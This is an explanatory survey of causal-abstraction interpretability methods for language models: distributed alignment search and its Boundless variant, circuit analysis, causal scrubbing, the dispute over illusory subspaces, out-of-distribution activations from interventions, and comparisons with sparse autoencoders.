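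The algorithm also does not explain how Alpaca compares two numbers. The variable "above the lower bound" is the result of a comparison, and the experiment does not show how the layers compute it from the digits. The comparison may not even be complete at layer 10. As with the apparent entailment variable in BERT, a subspace of several hundred dimensions could hold both the amount and the lower bound for later layers to compare. The team does not report searching inside the subspace to rule this out.

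Like DAS, Boundless DAS tests only algorithms that someone proposes. The team says on its project page, Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), that assuming the algorithm is known beforehand is unrealistic for many applications. They also warn that a failed alignment is inconclusive, because the right variable may have a non-linear representation or be spread over several tokens, which they again could not rotate together.

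An intermediate score can also mean that an algorithm is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. At one location, DAS aligned the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them worked in both directions. The alignment worked well within a group where "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. This suggested adding "A and B" as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula and ruled out an equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)". The approach reduces the need to guess the algorithm, but the researchers still have to define the task and an initial hypothesis, and they tested it mostly on single-variable algorithms.

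Later work gives some evidence that the boundary algorithm is useful for predicting model behavior on the price-tagging task. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the two-boundary algorithm to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They copied the variables from a new prompt into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the better of two versions of this method scored 0.86 after a change of currency format, while the model's confidence and a probe on the last token both scored 0.63. On unchanged prompts, the probe did better, scoring 0.955 against 0.907.

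### Whether the explanation is unique

Two of the four algorithms fit Alpaca, and they are compatible. The left-boundary algorithm is the two-boundary algorithm with one variable left out, so it should fit whenever the two-boundary algorithm does.

Incompatible algorithms can also fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team proposed two algorithms built from simpler logic gates and tried every way of assigning the gates to groups of neurons. Both algorithms reached perfect IIA. After removing redundant variants, they counted 159 perfect mappings between the algorithms and the network.

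They also started from the network instead of an algorithm. They deleted parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR by themselves. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect mappings, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

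These counts don't carry over directly to Alpaca. XOR has only four inputs, which give sixteen pairs of base and source that could expose a wrong algorithm, while price tagging has vastly more. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two locations as two explanations, although a network may just copy a variable, as Alpaca seems to do. Their finding that different algorithms both score perfectly is harder to dismiss, especially since Wu and colleagues compared only four hand-picked candidates. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also note that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control a model.

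### Comparing quantities and choosing pronouns

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions that require more than reading digits, such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. The team proposes that the models weigh rough cues about which number and which unit is larger, rather than converting both quantities to a common unit.

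They used plain DAS to compare several sets of variables. The best set had one variable for the difference between the numbers and one for the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. In Qwen3-4B-Base, its IIA ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across four layers and three random starts, and chance was 0.50. Variables for the size of each quantity on a common scale also scored above chance, but consistently lower than the best set.

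These DAS scores are evidence about how the models group the information, not about whether they use a rough heuristic, because adding the two logarithmic differences gives the exact answer, just as comparing the converted quantities does. The stronger evidence for heuristics comes from a statistical analysis of close comparisons. Which number and which unit was larger explained 76 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while the true difference between the quantities explained 2 per cent. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. A similar analysis of Alpaca's errors could show whether its boundary checks also become unreliable when the amount is close to a bound.

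Researchers still use Boundless DAS, but many set the size of the subspace by hand. Sasaki and colleagues gave each of their two main variables 512 dimensions and checked that other sizes led to the same ranking. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single dimension. A small fixed size limits how much the search can fit by accident, but the search may miss variables that need more dimensions.

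*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applies Boundless DAS to a task that models often fail. A text introduces a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", and the model must choose the pronoun for the technician in a later sentence. The study tests three mechanisms: retrieving the pronoun given for the technician, repeating the most recent pronoun, and following the stereotype for the occupation. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each mechanism in all six models it searched, with the best IIA ranging from 0.60 to 1.00. The subspace for repeating the most recent pronoun was distinct, but the other two overlapped.

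High scores did not always distinguish between the mechanisms. On a dataset designed to isolate retrieval of the given pronoun, the stereotype mechanism scored 1.00 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two scored 0.93 and 0.95.

The study also reports that a weighted mixture of the three accounts for 91 to 99.5 per cent of model behaviour. This figure measures the similarity between predicted and actual pronoun probabilities, not the share of correct predictions. The team fitted the mixture using swaps of whole activation vectors, without the subspaces Boundless DAS had learned. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mixture reached 97 per cent, but retrieval alone reached 95 per cent. The gain was much larger in Qwen2.5-7B, from 70 to 91.5 per cent.

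## How the Stanford work related to circuit analysis

Circuit analysis, the other main approach to studying language models' internals in 2023, works in the opposite direction from DAS. Researchers first find the components that matter for a behaviour, such as attention heads, and then work out what each one does. The components and their connections form a circuit. DAS instead starts with a finished algorithm and searches for where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables.

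One of the most studied circuits performs the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues later used to test non-linear maps. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the computation through several groups of attention heads. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the last token's residual stream, mainly about whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to attend to the other name, which they copy to the last token.

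Both approaches rely on interchange interventions. Circuit researchers usually call these activation patching, a term that also covers zeroing activations or adding noise to them. They typically patch everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour persists, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A DAS experiment patches one variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts, which tests what a particular location represents.

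The two approaches can complement each other. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found this on the name-completion task in *MIB*, a benchmark with one track for each approach. Wang and colleagues had shown that the four heads carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name, but had not separated the two signals within the heads' outputs. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to each signal, the squared error in predicting GPT-2's preference between the names was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. When they instead used directions that DAS found inside the same heads, the errors fell to 2.20 and 2.08.

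### Circuit analysis as a special case

Geiger and colleagues claim in their theory paper that circuit analysis is a special case of causal abstraction. Their high-level model has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is on when the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit. This model gives the network's normal output when the switch is off and the output that the behaviour requires when it is on. If the real network matches the high-level model in both cases, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

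This covers only part of what circuit researchers claim. The three-variable model has no variable for "the repeated name came second", so it can't describe what the heads do. Geiger and colleagues similarly note that erasing a concept from a network tests whether the network uses the concept but not how. Expressing the full name-completion account as a causal abstraction requires a high-level model with a variable for position.

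The two approaches also had partly separate communities. In a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter suggested that AI safety researchers were duplicating the work of Geiger, Icard and Potts, and gave causal scrubbing as a possible example. One of the causal scrubbing researchers replied that the team knew the Stanford work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

### Causal scrubbing

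Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing in 2022. Like IIA, it tests a hypothesis that consists of a high-level model and an alignment, but it uses the high-level model only to choose source inputs and never intervenes on it.

When scrubbing replaces the activations that stand for a variable, the variable must have the same value in the source input as in the base input. For the left equality in (A,A,B,B), the source could be (C,C,D,E) but not (A,B,C,C). Scrubbing also replaces activations in the parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, using activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Randomizing the supposedly irrelevant parts is an advantage over IIA, which can miss a pathway that the explanation leaves out.

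Scrubbing also makes separate copies of shared components. Suppose component B feeds both component C and the output, and C feeds the output too. In an ordinary run, B has a single value. Scrubbing can send C the value B takes on one input and send the output the value B takes on another. The output can then depend on three inputs, whereas ordinary swaps in this network could mix only two. The computation needed for this stricter test can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

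Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. For example, an equality network might have one group of neurons for the left equality and another for the right. Under a bad hypothesis, each group stores the whole input, and the output step reads the right pair of objects from the left-equality group and the left pair from the right-equality group. Scrubbing accepts this hypothesis because the only source that matches the base on the whole input is the base itself, so the swaps change nothing.

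An IIA test exposes the error. With base (A,A,B,B) and source (A,B,C,C), copying the left-equality group from the source into the base makes the network combine a False left equality with a True right equality, so it outputs False. The hypothesis predicts True because it combines the base's left pair with the source's right pair, and both pairs match.

Conversely, a wrong hypothesis can have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose a network has five identical units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the majority decides the answer. The hypothesis wrongly says that two units check only for "at least 5", two only for "at most 10", and one for both, and that the answer is True if at least four checks succeed. Replacing one unit's value at a time with its value on another input never changes the network's answer or the hypothesis's prediction, so the two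 always agree and IIA is perfect.

Scrubbing replaces all five units together. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and the base is 7. The "at least 5" units can then take their activations from 18, and the "at most 10" units from 1. The real units output False for both numbers, and on average the network outputs True only 11 times in 16. An IIA test with joint swaps, like those in the DAS experiments, would also detect this error.

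### The dispute over illusory subspaces

A sharper dispute concerned DAS itself. In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful swap along a direction does not show that the network normally uses that direction. Their example was a network that copies a number x to its output, with hidden activations h = (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The third activation carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

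Now take a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, and swap along the sum of the first two directions. By the one-dimensional swap formula,

$$h^{*} = (1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3,2,1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the direction had stored x. The first activation supplies the difference between the inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second activation, which the network normally never uses. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues described in 2026 work the same way.

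To look for the effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the name-completion circuit. They used DAS to find a single direction in the layer 8 MLP for the position of the names. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little. It has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output. The team also ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8.

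They measured how far each swap reduced the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The swaps came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that were not in the training data.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
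|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Causally connected part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Causally connected part of the residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer. After replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, the team found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

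The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Every part of the residual stream connects to something downstream, so the team defined the connected part as the directions that three name mover heads read. The DAS direction also closely matched the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). DAS had found a credible variable, but the team needed circuit analysis to distinguish it from the doubtful one, because these checks required already knowing the circuit.

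### The Stanford reply

In January 2024 the DAS team argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that the test for illusions would also reject directions the test's proponents accept. In the toy network, the accepted direction is (0, 0, 1). Its causally connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of only 1.8 by their calculation. The direction appears to lose most of its effect, as the MLP direction did.

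However, the calculation uses a vector shorter than length one, while a swap along a direction needs a unit vector. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one gives hidden activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors, but they say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, when in fact it removes it.

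The correction doesn't rescue the test in this network, though, because the supposedly illusory direction passes as well.

| Direction | Output after full swap | Connected part without rescaling | Connected part with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), accepted | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, illusory | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The toy network's output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer, so both connected parts are the same vector after rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where hundreds of directions affect the output. Makelov and colleagues themselves called the toy distinction artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the accepted and illusory directions.

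Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 per cent in the MLP as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 solves about 92 per cent of the examples and their own Alpaca scores were around 85 per cent. They object that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

GPT-2 is far from the situation in that example. Its average logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7 per cent reduction would lower the ratio to between 6 and 7. Makelov and colleagues argue that the reduction matters because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three with an effect of this size would flip the answer. Still, anyone judging the MLP direction by IIA would have rejected it, so the result does not show DAS giving a high score to an illusory variable.

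The reply's own experiments illustrate what IIA can miss. DAS found 0 per cent IIA for every individual head in layer 8. Yet when the team searched the heads together, leaving out one at a time, the score fell most without head 6 or head 10, both of which Wang and colleagues had already singled out. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the position signal jointly. The zeros fit that conclusion, but they may also mean that each head shifts the model's preference too little to flip an answer.

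In their second real-world example, Makelov and colleagues did change the model's answers with a swap. They found MLP directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it probably would not generalize, and that it supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". Their objection is a good reason not to treat such a direction as the location of a fact, and Makelov and colleagues had reached the same conclusion. Makelov and colleagues also showed that small edits to an MLP's weights can work through nearly the same mechanism, which may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

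Both sides expect directions like these to be common in MLP layers. Wu and colleagues see them as facts about how the network represents information and reject the word "illusion". The label matters little for controlling a model, but whatever it is called, a direction that works only by activating an unused pathway does not explain the model's normal behaviour.

The theory paper similarly distinguishes control from explanation. Geiger and colleagues warn that steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations, can affect outputs through a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. They say an interchange intervention on such a vector can have no effect. This is true when the whole vector is constant, but a rotated swap can still change a constant part of a vector whose other parts vary. In the toy network, the second activation is zero on every input,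 yet the swap sets it to 2.

### Activations outside the normal range

No input to the toy network produces (3, 2, 1), because the first and third activations are always equal. But swapping along the accepted direction gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. So an unnatural combination of activations is not enough to show that an explanation is bad.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed how common such combinations are in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If a model's natural activations fill a circle and a swap takes one coordinate from each of two points, some results land outside the circle. They proved that the same happens for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured clear shifts away from natural activations in real models under three methods, including Boundless DAS in a reproduction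 of the Alpaca experiment.

Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim. If the shift has no effect on later layers, as with the first activation in the toy network, it doesn't affect conclusions about the output. It does matter if the shift activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes the classification in both test cases. In one of them, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version, the same intervention gives the expected class in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so testing only the first contexts would not reveal the problem.

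As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training for differences between the activations after a swap and the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In the Alpaca setting, a small penalty reduced the shift from natural activations without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, training with the penalty alone produced alignments that transferred better to unfamiliar classes. However, the penalty also reduces harmless shifts, and Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the shift is smaller.

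### Sparse autoencoders and the benchmark comparison

Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in late 2023, let researchers look for features without a prior hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features and then reconstructs the activations from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active on any input. Researchers then have to work out what the features represent, and the reconstruction is never perfect.

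Mueller and colleagues compared these features with DAS on variables from proposed algorithms. They used publicly available autoencoders and trained a mask to select the features that best matched each variable, and trained another to select ordinary neurons in the same way. The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers and types of source input.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
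|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS scored highest on nearly every variable, and autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. One exception was the carry in Gemma 2, where every method scored around chance. Mueller and colleagues, including joint first author Geiger, who also led the work on DAS, do not find DAS's lead surprising. DAS is the only method compared that shapes its features to fit the proposed algorithm, while the masks only choose among existing features. The benchmark also tests only variables that researchers already had in mind, so it does not measure how well autoencoders reveal unexpected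 ones, which is a large part of their appeal.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team in a follow-up competition added non-linear functions to DAS training and raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. The score for the carry did not improve, although Mueller and colleagues had hoped more complex features would help there. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' results on non-linear maps and call for more controls.

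In their May 2026 work on grouping inputs, Li and colleagues use DAS to find the alignment behind the groups, and a classifier on autoencoder features to predict the group of a new input. They applied this method, with a variant of DAS, to the language spoken in a city, which Llama 3.1 8B stores together with the city's country and continent. The DAS variant reached an IIA of only 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. The classifier reproduced the grouping on new inputs with 90 per cent accuracy.

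The 98 per cent score is weak evidence for a language variable, because a swap that did nothing would also score well within a group that shares one language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general. The autoencoder features that best predicted the groups were only loosely connected to the languages, and the pattern was much easier to see from the lists of cities.
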